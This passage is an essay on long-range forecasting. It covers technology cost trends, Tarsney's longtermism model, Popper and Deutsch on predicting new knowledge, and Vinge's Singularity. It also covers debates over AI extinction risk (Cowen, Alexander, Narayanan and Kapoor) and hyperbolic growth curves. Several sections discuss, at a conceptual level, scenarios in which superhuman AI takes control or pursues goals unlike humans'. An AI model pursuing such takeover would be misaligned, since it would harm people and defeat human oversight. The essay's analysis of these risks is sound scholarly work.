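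Solar power provides a test of the method on later data. Solar modules cost 82 cents per watt of capacity in 2013, and extending their usual fall of 10% a year gives about 30 cents for 2023. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) puts the actual 2023 figure at about 26 cents. The two figures use dollars of different years, but the difference is small compared with the model's typical ten-year error for solar, which is about a factor of two. The paper also reports that actual renewable costs have typically stayed within the method's 95% forecast ranges. That is encouraging, though Farmer helped to invent the method and the ranges are wide. For example, the 2013 forecast gave a 5% chance that solar modules would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013.

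Knowing more about a technology may not improve forecasts much. An experience curve assumes that cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production, the total ever made, doubles. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, compared such curves with simple time trends for 51 products. The experience curves did only slightly better, even though they were given the true figures for future production, which no real forecaster would have. This is because cumulative production usually grows at a steady rate, so knowing it adds little to knowing the date.

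### What holds up better

Errors stop growing if a quantity tends to return to some normal level. Baumgärtner and Farmer found this in the cost of installing solar panels and connecting them to the grid. Costs differ widely between countries, but on average only about 85% of the gap between a country's cost and the world average remains a year later, so the effects of old shocks fade. With the same 10% yearly shocks as before, the typical error in forecasting that gap would level off at a factor of about 1.2. Long-range forecasts would also be less informative, because only 4% of today's gap would remain after twenty years and every country would get nearly the same forecast.

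Other quantities are predictable because they change slowly. Everyone who will be over thirty at the end of 2056 is already alive, so a forecast of their number depends only on deaths and, for a single country, migration. How much electricity a solar panel can produce in a given country depends mostly on geography. Some prices have also changed little. Farmer and Lafond report that the price of coal, after inflation, has varied by a factor of about three in 150 years, and that the prices of more than a hundred minerals and fuels have each changed less than tenfold over a century.

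Physical limits can rule out some futures without determining which of the others will happen. Fuel makes up about 40% of the cost of electricity from coal, and power stations turn only about a third of coal's energy into electricity. Even if engineers doubled this efficiency and everything except the fuel became free, the electricity would still cost a fifth as much as before, assuming the price of coal stayed flat. Solar modules, by contrast, became about 2,330 times cheaper between 1956 and 2013.

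A limit can also show that a trend must end. According to Baumgärtner and Farmer, solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036 if they kept growing at their current rates, so their growth has to slow before then, and it may slow much sooner. In 2015, Farmer and Lafond calculated that solar would provide 20% of the world's energy by 2027 if past growth continued, but in late 2026 it is still far short of that. They gave the figure only for perspective, and warned that production is more likely than cost to depart from its trend.

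Breaking a total into parts sometimes reveals a limit that isn't visible in the overall trend. Wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year, but the other costs of building a wind farm have not fallen. As turbines get cheaper, those other costs make up more of the total. Baumgärtner and Farmer therefore expect wind power to approach a minimum of about $35 per megawatt-hour, while solar continues to fall to about $8 by 2050. Extrapolating from wind power's past cost would miss this minimum, although their forecast would also be wrong if someone found a cheaper way to install turbines.

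### Tarsney's model of lasting effects

Some states, most clearly extinction, last once the world has entered them. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2022) uses this idea to examine longtermism, the view that what people should do depends mainly on how their actions affect the very distant future. He points out that some of these effects are easy to predict, despite the natural objection that nobody can predict them. For example, a corrosion-resistant object buried deep underground will probably still be there in a million years. It is much harder to find an effect that both lasts and matters.

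He compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life, which he takes as one unit of value. The alternative is to reduce the risk of human extinction, for example through research on pandemics. He counts only the benefits of this research that come more than a thousand years from now.

Tarsney next estimates how much the money raises the probability that civilisation will exist in a thousand years. He assumes that if everyone worked on nothing else for the whole period, they could raise it by at least one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so it raises the probability by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, or one chance in 50 trillion.

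Even if the money does save civilisation, a later event may cancel the difference. Another catastrophe might destroy civilisation anyway. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have evolved or arrived from elsewhere to take its place. If such events happen at an average rate of r per year, the chance that none has happened after t years is

e^(−rt)

Tarsney multiplies the value of each future year by this persistence term, adds up the results, and multiplies the total by the one-in-50-trillion chance.

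Suppose first that humanity stays on Earth and that each year is worth about as much as a year today, which he puts at 600,000 units. Adding up e^(−rt) over a very long future gives about 1/r, so the expected value is

2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 600,000 ÷ r = 0.000000012 ÷ r

This exceeds one unit, the value of the health programmes, only if r is below 0.000000012 a year, or about one cancelling event every 83 million years. Tarsney thinks this condition is extremely demanding, since the chance of another intelligent species evolving on Earth might alone exceed that rate.

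He also considers a future in which humanity starts settling other stars in a thousand years and spreads at a tenth of the speed of light. The volume of space within reach grows with the cube of time, so later years are worth far more. In this scenario, the research does better than the health programmes if r is below 0.000135 a year, or about one cancelling event every 7,400 years.

| Cancelling events per year (r) | Chance of none in 10,000 years | Value if humanity stays on Earth | Value if humanity settles the stars |
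|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.005% | 0.00001 | 0.0003 |
| 0.0001 | 37% | 0.0001 | 3.3 |
| 0.00001 | 90% | 0.001 | 33,000 |
| 0.000001 | 99% | 0.01 | 47 million |

Nobody knows r. Tarsney is fairly confident that it is below 1% a year, but he sees no clear reason to rule out values so low that they would hardly matter over 100 trillion years. He therefore asks how much a small probability of a low rate would change the answer. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that humanity will settle the stars and, if it does, a one in a thousand chance that r is one in a million a year or less. The chance that both are true is one in a million, but if they are, the research is worth at least 47 million units. Its expected value is therefore at least 47 units, against one for the health programmes.

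Nearly all of that value comes from a one-in-a-million scenario, and even then the money has only one chance in 50 trillion of making the difference. Tarsney is uneasy about letting such tiny probabilities decide what people should do. His assumptions are deliberately unfavourable to longtermism, and more generous ones would make the argument depend less on remote possibilities. If the money bought a one in ten billion chance of saving civilisation, and life in the solar system became a hundred times as valuable, the research would still be the better choice with r as high as 0.6% a year, even if humanity never spread beyond the solar system. The model needs only one feature of the future, whether civilisation exists, to depend on what people do now, and nothing in it suggests that anyone can foresee what life will be like in the year 3000.

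That makes survival an unusually favourable case. Tarsney notes that later generations can more easily undo reforms of institutions or values, or make those reforms themselves if people today fail to. In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad (2021) similarly suggests that longtermism holds for a narrower range of decisions than many of its supporters suppose.

### Predicting what people will learn

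A cost trend contains no description of the inventions that will continue it. The philosopher Karl Popper thought that the impossibility of describing future discoveries made history itself unpredictable. His target was "historicism", by which he meant the belief that social scientists can discover laws of history and use them to foretell its course. His argument in *The Poverty of Historicism* runs:

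1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore, nobody can predict the future course of history.

According to an article on Mises Wire, the second step is the key one. Popper defends it by arguing that anyone who could predict a piece of future knowledge would already have it. For example, a physicist who set out the theory of relativity in 1890 as a forecast for 1905 would have discovered it in 1890.

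This argument is convincing for the content of a discovery, but people can predict other things about what they will learn. A patient waiting for a blood test can predict that she will know the result by Friday without knowing it now. Farmer and Lafond could forecast that solar modules would get cheaper without knowing how engineers would manage it. The conclusion is therefore too broad. Popper accepted a narrower version, which rules out predicting historical developments only to the extent that new knowledge influences them. He allowed predictions of what will happen under stated conditions.

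A defender of Popper could point out that an unforeseen discovery might end any trend, and that a statistical model doesn't explain why the trend has lasted so far. Both are reasons to give a wide range rather than to refuse to forecast. The errors that Farmer and Lafond measured already include the effects of past breaks in trends, but they may be a poor guide to a break larger than any in the data, such as one caused by a transformative technology.

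The physicist David Deutsch takes Popper's argument further in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He distinguishes prediction, which follows from a good explanation, from prophecy, which claims to know what nobody can know yet. He argues that no good explanation can give even the probability of an outcome that new knowledge will significantly affect. He adds that prophecy leans towards pessimism, because people can use today's knowledge to foresee problems but not the solutions that others will create later. One of his examples of prophecy comes from the physicist Albert Michelson, who said in 1894 that scientists had discovered the more important laws of physics. Quantum theory and relativity followed within about a decade.

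But new knowledge creates dangers as well as solutions, and people can't foresee those either. Tarsney observes that most of the existential risks that worry people most today were unimaginable a hundred years ago. A forecaster in 1926 who foresaw neither antibiotics nor nuclear weapons would have been too pessimistic about infectious disease and too optimistic about how destructive a war could be. Whether ignorance of future knowledge makes a forecast too pessimistic therefore depends on what the forecast is about.

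Forecasts of energy costs have been both too high and too low. Baumgärtner and Farmer say that the models used to study climate policy long overestimated the future cost of renewables, as Deutsch would expect. But according to Farmer and Lafond, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. Two examples can't show which error is more common, but they show that forecasts don't always err towards pessimism.

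If, as Deutsch argues, nobody can assign probabilities to outcomes that depend on new knowledge, it is also hard to see how he can know which way forecasts of them will err. He could point to a record of overly pessimistic forecasts, but he would then be extrapolating a trend, much as Farmer and Lafond do.

Deutsch (2007), in *What Are You Optimistic About?*, bases his own optimism on a different claim, that solutions are always possible because no law of physics limits human improvement. Even if he is right, people may not find a particular solution in time. A vaccine that takes ten years to develop is no help against a disease that kills everyone in two. Anyone who uses Deutsch's argument to play down a specific danger therefore needs some evidence about how quickly people are likely to find a solution.

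## Forecasting past a transformative technology

Farmer and Lafond's error ranges are valid only if the future brings the same kinds of surprise as the past. A technology that changed society as much as farming or industry did might bring different kinds, and some writers think nobody can forecast what would follow such a change. Their argument grew out of an older idea about machines that design better machines.

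### From Good to Vinge

Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the idea to the computer scientist Alan Turing, who said in 1951 that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human powers and might take control. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1962) worked out how this might happen. He imagined engineers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then of a human baby, and then, for only a little more money, of the baby Newton. They would educate this last machine, teach it how it worked and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978, and he expected science to advance far faster afterwards than it ever had.

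Good's better-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first such machine before 2000.

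Good wrote that this would transform society in an "unimaginable" way, but he did not conclude that forecasting was hopeless. In 1962 he had forecast that, after the explosion, the end of disease would cause overpopulation, efficient robots would put people out of work, and an American and a Russian machine might decide to merge, which could lead to world government.

The claim that nobody can see past an intelligence explosion came from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer. He first met the problem while writing fiction. According to a passage quoted in *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the AI reference site Arbital, Vinge once tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write that story.

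Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, turned this into a general claim. He reported that science fiction writers who tried to extrapolate technology were running into an "opaque wall" across the future. He argued that the creation of greater-than-human intelligence would force people to discard their existing models of the world. He called this point the Singularity, a word the mathematician John von Neumann had earlier applied to ever-faster technical progress. Vinge said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, so four years of that period remain.

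Vinge didn't hold strictly to the idea of a wall. In the same paper he wrote that people could make the Singularity less harmful by setting its initial conditions, which would require them to foresee some effects of their choices. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to criticise the concept, and 13 did, as he records in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Vinge's reply, *Singularity*, claims only that progress after superhuman intelligence would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances, and he admitted that he liked speculating about it. Hanson was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". This milder claim is much easier to defend, but it doesn't specify which things would become harder to predict, or by how much.

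### Four different barriers

People who talk about the Singularity often treat several different ideas as one. Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI risk, argued that someone who extends the trend in computing power to 2099 cannot also claim that the world after superhuman AI is completely unpredictable. There are also at least four arguments for a barrier to prediction, which need to be kept separate because they have different consequences.

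One difficulty is that agents more intelligent than the forecaster may be making the decisions. If she could work out exactly what such an agent would do, she would be as intelligent as it is. Vinge distinguishes a mind that is like a human's but faster from one that is better in kind, and he doubts that a dog's mind would reach any human insight even if it ran for a thousand years. A forecaster might eventually follow the reasoning of the faster mind, but more time and data won't help her follow that of a mind that is better in kind.

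Another barrier is the lack of comparable past cases, which leaves the forecaster without a base rate. Scott Alexander's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, published on Astral Codex Ten, illustrates this with two counts. Of perhaps a hundred major inventions since the beginning of farming, none has killed everyone, which suggests that the risk from AI is near 0%. But on about a dozen occasions one species in the human family gave rise to a more intelligent one, and Alexander says the successor wiped out its predecessor each time, which suggests a risk near 100%. Both counts are rough, and the second simplifies a good deal of prehistory. Because the base rate depends on which cases are counted, the forecaster has to justify that choice. This barrier should weaken as people gain experience with capable AI systems, although experience from before AI becomes transformative can't fully substitute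 for experience from afterwards.

Change might also speed up. Vinge thought that developments people expected in a million years might arrive within a century. Even a much smaller acceleration would matter. If costs and technologies started changing ten times as fast, a five-year forecast would cover fifty years of change at the old rate. In the earlier example from Farmer and Lafond's model, the typical error would grow from a factor of 1.3 to 5.7. The forecaster's methods would still work, but over fewer calendar years.

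Finally, early choices may lead to very different outcomes. Vinge compares the Singularity to an avalanche that small things can trigger and nobody knows quite how to steer. AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* shows that uncertainty about the ball's path grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk. An uncertainty the size of an atom grows to 2.4 centimetres after twelve collisions, and no amount of skill can prevent this.

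Everyone can nonetheless predict that the pinball will end up at the bottom of the table. A transformative technology would be harder to forecast than pinball if small early events decided both the path and the final state, such as whether one government controls all advanced AI. Averaging the possible outcomes would then produce a forecast that matches none of them. But an outcome fixed early would also last, so people living after the transition might find their long-run future easier to predict than we do.

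### Predicting the winner but not the moves

The argument from superior ability proves less than it seems to, because someone who can't predict a stronger player's moves may still be able to predict the result. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines the chess champion Garry Kasparov playing an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky plays far too badly to tell them apart by their moves. He can predict either player's next move only by looking for the best move himself, so he would make the same prediction for both. But he still expects Kasparov to win, because he believes Kasparov is the stronger player.

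Arbital develops the point with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov by 3.5 games to 2.5 in 1997, according to *Chess and Informatics*. Suppose a woman playing Deep Blue assigns a probability to each of its possible moves on every turn, and a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to her probabilities. Her forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but she should expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

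Surprises also mean opposite things in the two games. If Deep Blue makes a move she thought unlikely, the move is probably stronger than she realised, which would make her position worse than she believed, whereas an unlikely move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder. She therefore knows something about how each game will end that is not in her forecasts of the individual moves.

Arbital adds that people may be able to predict a capable agent's methods without knowing its goals. Almost any large project needs energy, for example, so someone who found superconducting cables in an alien machine could guess that the cables carried electricity, even without knowing the machine's purpose.

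But unlike a forecaster of civilisation, the chess player knows what her opponent wants. A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* observes that probabilities for each of Kasparov's moves are not enough to predict the result, because one also has to know that he is trying to win. People disagree about what a superhuman AI would want. Its ability is a reason for hope or fear depending on whether it wants what humans want.

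She also knows the rules. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a novice cannot imagine everything a chess program might do on the board but can be sure that it won't knock the board over. Nobody has a comparable list of what a superhuman agent could do in the world. A chess game also has only two players, and the result is usually what one of them wanted. A society with many powerful agents might end up with a result that none of them wanted, as sometimes happens when countries drift into war.

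We can still make a conditional forecast past a transformative technology. If one agent is much more capable than everyone who might oppose it, and it wants a certain result, it will probably get it. This is much better than knowing nothing, but it isn't enough to judge whether optimism is justified.

### Cowen's case for going ahead

In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (Marginal Revolution, 2023), the economist Tyler Cowen argues that most living Americans have known only their country's dominance and a period without radical technological change, and that AI is ending that period. Nobody had much idea what printing or fossil fuels would bring when they were new. He says that nobody can now predict AI's medium- or long-term effects either, though people can predict the short term imperfectly.

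He therefore recommends "radical agnosticism", on which every specific scenario, including extinction caused by AI, is unlikely. He also suspects that long discussions of the subject make people too gloomy. Destroying things is easier than creating them, so a story in which everything ends is easier to tell than one in which a complicated society continues to work.

Cowen anticipates the objection that nobody should board a plane with no idea whether it can land. He answers that the calm period is ending anyway, so people will face radical uncertainty whatever they do and should ask what they will get in return for it. He expects AI to make intelligence widely available and to help with other existential risks. He also wants the United States to keep its lead over China and sees no prospect of an international agreement. He concludes that society should "take the plunge", though he supports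 work on making AI safe and has funded some of it.

Alexander calls it the "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy" to conclude that things will be fine because nobody has any idea what will happen. He asks readers to imagine that astronomers have spotted an alien starship a hundred miles long heading for Earth. Having no idea what it will do would not reassure anyone.

Alexander then considers what Cowen could mean. Cowen may be relying on a low base rate for human extinction, but then he needs to explain why past inventions are the right comparison. Or perhaps he thinks that extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes and so has about a 1% chance. But the aliens might want to study us, or their religion might require them to give out gingerbread, and nobody would count those as equally likely. This method would also let anyone lower the estimated risk by adding more scenarios to the list. Or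 perhaps Cowen thinks that an unproven danger should count as zero. Alexander compares this to the early weeks of Covid-19, when some doctors treated a lack of studies on whether the virus spread between people as a reason to believe that it didn't. Alexander put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 33% and asked Cowen to give a number too.

Alexander is right that ignorance does not make a good outcome likely. But he also says that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a 50% probability, and total ignorance doesn't justify 50% any more than it justifies 1%. Under his rule, a person who knew nothing about the aliens would have to give 50% each to their being friendly, hostile and indifferent, which adds up to 150%.

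Cowen is less agnostic than he claims. In the same post, he says the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad, which is a forecast about the medium or long term. His example of printing also shows how much the horizon matters. He credits printing with making the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, but he also associates it with the Wars of Religion, which came first.

The best defence of Cowen treats his argument as a comparison between pressing ahead with AI and slowing it down, which does not require believing that AI is safe. Slowing AI down also leads to a future that nobody can foresee, and that future might include a pandemic or a war that AI would have prevented. If people are equally ignorant about both distant futures, their ignorance gives them no reason to prefer either, and they can decide based on the nearer benefits, which they can foresee.

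That is a much better argument than "it will be fine", but it still needs a medium-term forecast. Suppose that slowing down carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, and that going ahead would make the future 5% more valuable if civilisation survives. Slowing down is then worth 0.9, and going ahead is worth 1.05 multiplied by the chance of survival, so going ahead is better only if its risk of catastrophe is below about 14%. Cowen can decline to say how large the risk is, but on these numbers he has to believe that going ahead adds no more than about four percentage points to it. If going ahead carried the 33% risk that Alexander estimates, it would make sense only if slowing down carried a risk of at least about 30%.

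Even when nobody can predict what a technology will do, a society that slows down can usually speed up again later, whereas nobody can reverse an extinction. That is a reason to wait if a few more years would teach people something useful. Cowen's strongest answer is that China would not wait, so Americans would give up their lead and learn little. This may be true, but it is a claim about how governments will behave over the next few years, so evidence can bear on it.

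### A forecast that mixes two futures

Writers who can't see past the threshold can still work out how much their ignorance should affect each horizon. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of having crossed the threshold is 20% after five years, 60% after twenty and 90% after seventy-five. If society has not crossed it, there is an 85% chance that the world is better than today. If society has crossed it, people disagree completely, and their estimates of that chance run from 10% to 90%. Call the chance of having crossed p, and the chance of a better world after crossing q. As in the earlier example about 2035, the overall chance of a better world is a weighted average of the two cases:

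(1 − p) × 0.85 + p × q

At five years, the most pessimistic view of the crossing gives 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 70%, and the most optimistic gives 86%.

| Years ahead | Chance of having crossed | Overall chance if q is 10% | Overall chance if q is 50% | Overall chance if q is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 70% | 78% | 86% |
| 20 | 60% | 40% | 64% | 88% |
| 75 | 90% | 18% | 54% | 90% |

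The gap between the gloomiest and most hopeful forecasts grows from 16 percentage points at five years to 48 at the medium horizon and 72 at seventy-five years. Everyone in the table is optimistic about the next five years, even those who expect the crossing to go terribly, because the crossing probably won't have happened by then. At seventy-five years, the forecast depends almost entirely on q.

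A reasonable person can therefore give different verdicts for different horizons. Someone who puts q at 40% would give a better world a 76% chance in five years, 58% in twenty and about 45% in seventy-five. She moves from optimism to mild pessimism only because the chance of having crossed rises with time. She doesn't expect any present trend to reverse by itself, and her opinion of the technology stays the same.

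The policy writer Dean Ball reasons in much this way in Hyperdimensional's *How I Approach AI Policy*, from October 2025. He thought existing laws and institutions could, with some effort, handle most of his concerns about the language models of the time. But he thought later systems, able to pursue goals over long periods and learn from experience, might require people to rethink almost everything about their civilisation. He guessed that someone would first build them between 2029 and 2035, though a much later date would not have surprised him. His two judgements concern different technologies, and the date matters only because it affects which of them people will be living with.

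A columnist who reports the range of 18% to 90% at seventy-five years as "the long-run future looks bleak" has assumed a low value of q without saying so, because the range itself isn't a pessimistic forecast. Giving the range without choosing a value of q is honest, but it doesn't yet produce a forecast that anyone could score.

The example also makes several simplifications. It keeps the 85% fixed at every horizon, although forecasts of ordinary trends become less certain with distance. It assumes that the date of the crossing does not affect how well it goes. If an early crossing would leave people less time to prepare, news that AI is advancing quickly should raise p and lower q. The example also ignores how much better or worse the future would be, so a 90% chance of a slight improvement with a 10% chance of extinction counts as 90%.

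The table also uses the same q for a world in the middle of an upheaval and a world that has had decades to recover from one. Suppose instead that q is 40% for the first fifty-five years after a crossing and 80% after that. The overall chance of a better world is then 76% at five years, 58% at twenty and about 69% at seventy-five, the familiar pattern of a good near term, a dangerous medium term and a brighter long run. But q can rise like this only if most bad outcomes are temporary, as a depression or a war might be, and not if the main danger is extinction.

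### If institutions set the pace

The mixture also assumes that society either has crossed the threshold or hasn't, and some researchers doubt that AI will divide the future so neatly. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can, is not a clear or useful threshold (summarised in Berkman Klein Center, 2025). They say that what matters is how the technology spreads, which takes a long time. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish inventing AI methods, turning them into products and getting people to adopt those products, each of which happens at its own pace. They expect the large economic and social effects to take decades.

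They describe a world with AI far more advanced than today's, but even they say they don't know what comes after it. They suggest that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have seen far past it.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, restate the position for a time of faster progress. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they disagree with people who think superintelligence would overcome every other obstacle. In their view, how fast people and organisations change will limit how fast society does. They disagree equally with those who treat present institutions as fixed and want technology to fit around them.

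Their main example is medicine. Some enthusiasts expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly, and sceptics reply that clinical trials take years however fast anyone discovers drugs. Suppose that finding a drug takes four years and testing it takes eight. AI that made discovery instantaneous would only reduce the total from twelve years to eight. Kapoor and colleagues agree that testing is the bottleneck but argue that people can speed it up too. If computer simulation and better regulation halved the testing time, the total would fall further, to four years. The future of medicine would then depend on whether people choose to make such reforms, which we can't predict from a trend in AI capabilities.

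They also take seriously the modern version of Good's intelligence explosion, in which AI automates AI research, but they think the evidence for it relies too heavily on tasks whose answers are easy to check. They see a widening gap between AI's performance on those tasks and on open-ended work, which Good's machine would need to do well. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers. But this result applies to the agents of 2026 and is a poor guide to how long the gap will last, which is presumably why the researchers plan to repeat the test with each new generation.

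If they are right, several barriers to prediction are lower. Electricity and the internet become useful comparisons again. Change does not suddenly become ten times as fast, and people have time to notice and correct mistakes. A twenty-year forecast would deserve more confidence than the 40% to 88% range in the table suggests.

The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, thinks the 2025 essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and warns that AI may be very different from normal technology. Readers' motives have no bearing on whether the essay is right, but a technology can arrive gradually and still be unlike anything before it. Gradual change gives people more warning without necessarily making the outcome more familiar. Industrialisation took generations, yet an English farmer in 1760 could not have foreseen the world of 1900.

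A stronger reply is that institutions may delay the benefits of AI much more than its dangers. A new drug needs trials, regulators, doctors and hospitals, whereas someone who uses AI to attack a power grid or design a disease needs nobody's approval and could do great harm by succeeding once. In that case, slow institutions would make the medium term worse, because harms would arrive as soon as the technology allowed them, while cures waited for regulators. Kapoor and colleagues' partial answer is to make society more resilient, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks. This should work reasonably well against harms from which a society can recover, but it would do little against a catastrophe that left no survivors.

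Competition might also gradually remove the bottlenecks. Vinge argued in 1993 that every advance in automation brings such an advantage that a country banning it would only ensure that someone else got it first. If so, the least cautious country or company would determine how fast automation spread, and the average institution would have to keep up. The record so far is mixed, since rules can delay a useful technology for some time. Kapoor and colleagues mention resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI.

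The two sides disagree about the length of the "diffusion gap", which people can measure. Alexander's median guess was ten years. If the gap turns out to be a year or two even in closely regulated fields such as medicine, it will be hard to maintain that institutions determine how fast the technology spreads.

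## Growth curves fitted to thousands of years of history

World economic growth has sped up sharply at least twice in the past 10,000 years, first with farming and then with industry. That record is the closest thing we have to a base rate for whether another technology could speed up growth again. Several researchers have fitted curves to the record, and some of these curves reach infinity within the lifetimes of people alive today. None of the researchers expects an infinite population or economy, but they disagree about what to expect instead.

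### How a growing quantity can reach infinity

Exponential growth has a constant rate. An economy that grows by 2% a year doubles about every 35 years, however large it becomes. In hyperbolic growth the rate itself rises with size. If y is the size of the economy and s is a constant, the simplest versions of the two are:

- Exponential: dy/dt = s × y
- Hyperbolic: dy/dt = s × y²

The hyperbolic version reaches infinity because 1/y falls by the same amount every year. The rate of change of 1/y is −(1/y²) × dy/dt, which equals −s. If the economy starts at size y₀, 1/y therefore reaches zero after 1/(s × y₀) years, at which point y is infinite.

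Since s × y₀ is the growth rate at the start, the time left is one divided by the current growth rate. An economy growing at 2% would have fifty years left. After twenty-five years, it would have doubled in size and be growing at 4%, with twenty-five years left. Exponential growth at 2% would make it only 2.7 times as large after fifty years.

The curve reaches infinity in a finite time if the growth rate rises in proportion to y^B, where y is size and B is any positive number, not only 1. The time left is 1/(B × the current growth rate), so a smaller B postpones the infinity.

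### Von Foerster's doomsday

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, applied this idea to the number of people in the world. In most species, they reasoned, crowding slows growth because individuals compete for food. But humans communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at overcoming nature and might therefore grow faster. They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted this curve:

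N = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. The typical error was about 7%. The denominator reaches zero at 2026.87, or 13 November 2026. The margin of error was 5.5 years either way, so the exact day was a joke. That day is a Friday and von Foerster's birthday, as Yakovenko (2025) points out in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*.

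| Year | Population from the formula (billions) | Actual population (billions, approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.59 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

The real population stayed above the curve for three decades. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports that the formula did better in the 1970s and 1980s than many demographers' projections. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found population still above the curve in 1994, about halfway to the doomsday date. The curve overtook the real population around then. By 2000 it was about an eighth too high, and by 2020 it gave more than three times the real population.

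The theory that growth speeds up as population rises stopped being true in 1968, but anyone who checked only the population totals could have thought it was doing well for another twenty-five years. According to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020), world population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved. The formula required only 1.7% in 1968, so the population was building up a lead over the predicted totals. The growth rate the formula required then rose to 3.7% in 2000 and 14% in 2020.

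The cause was a fall in births. Women had an average of 4.97 children in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s, according to UN figures in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020). Roodman cites the economist Oded Galor's explanation that better technology made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and invested more in each. Richer societies were now having fewer children, whereas for most of history extra output had allowed more people to survive.

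Von Foerster and his colleagues expected technology to keep everyone fed, but thought their great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death". They proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would roughly halve the birth rate. Nobody built one, but the birth rate is now slightly below half its 1960 level. Warnings like theirs may have helped a little, since a forecast can lead people to act in ways that prevent it from coming true.

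The passing of 13 November 2026 added almost nothing to this evidence, because population had been below the curve for some thirty years. According to the paper's subtitle, the forecast of infinite population was also conditional on growth continuing as it had for the previous two thousand years. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really believe population would become infinite and was using the equation to get attention. The forecast's failure also doesn't show that economic output can't accelerate, since the curve described only population.

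The population curve fitted by von Foerster and colleagues shows how little a close fit to the past can guarantee. They were reassured that they had to extend it in time by only 4% beyond their data. But in the formula, population grows almost tenfold between 1958 and 2020, as much as it had in the six centuries before 1958.

Yakovenko refitted the population curve with data up to 2023, which moved the date at which it reaches infinity to 2030. He found that simple hyperbolic growth had held only from about 1700 to 2000, not for two thousand years. He then modified the curve so that, instead of becoming infinite, population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and falls to 5.82 billion by 2062, whereas the UN expects the peak in the mid-2080s.

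His forecast looks wrong. The population was 8.06 billion in 2023 and growing by roughly 70 million a year, so it has probably already passed his maximum. The fall he predicts would average 75 million people a year, more than now die each year. Unless deaths rose enormously, there would have to be hardly any births. The symmetrical curve he chose avoids infinity and fits the recent slowdown, but neither is a reason to expect the decline to mirror the rise.

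### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that growth came in steps. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, a paper he revised until the end of 2000, divides the past two million years into three periods, or modes. Within each, the economy's underlying growth was exponential. These are the figures from his version of May 2000:

| Mode | Doubling time of world output | When it became dominant |
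|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | About 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | About 2020 |

The dates for industry look odd because the model's change from farming to industry is slow and was still under way in 2000. The world economy was then doubling about every fifteen years, not every six.

Output grew about 246 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 144 times as fast under industry as under farming. If a fourth mode sped growth up by one of these factors, output would double every 1.3 or 2.3 weeks. To estimate when that mode would begin, Hanson assumed that output would grow about as much during the industrial mode as it had during an earlier one. Depending on which earlier mode he used and how he measured growth, he got 1976, 1996, 2067, 2072, 2075 or 2120. He concluded that, if history was a guide, a dramatic change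 was likely within a century.

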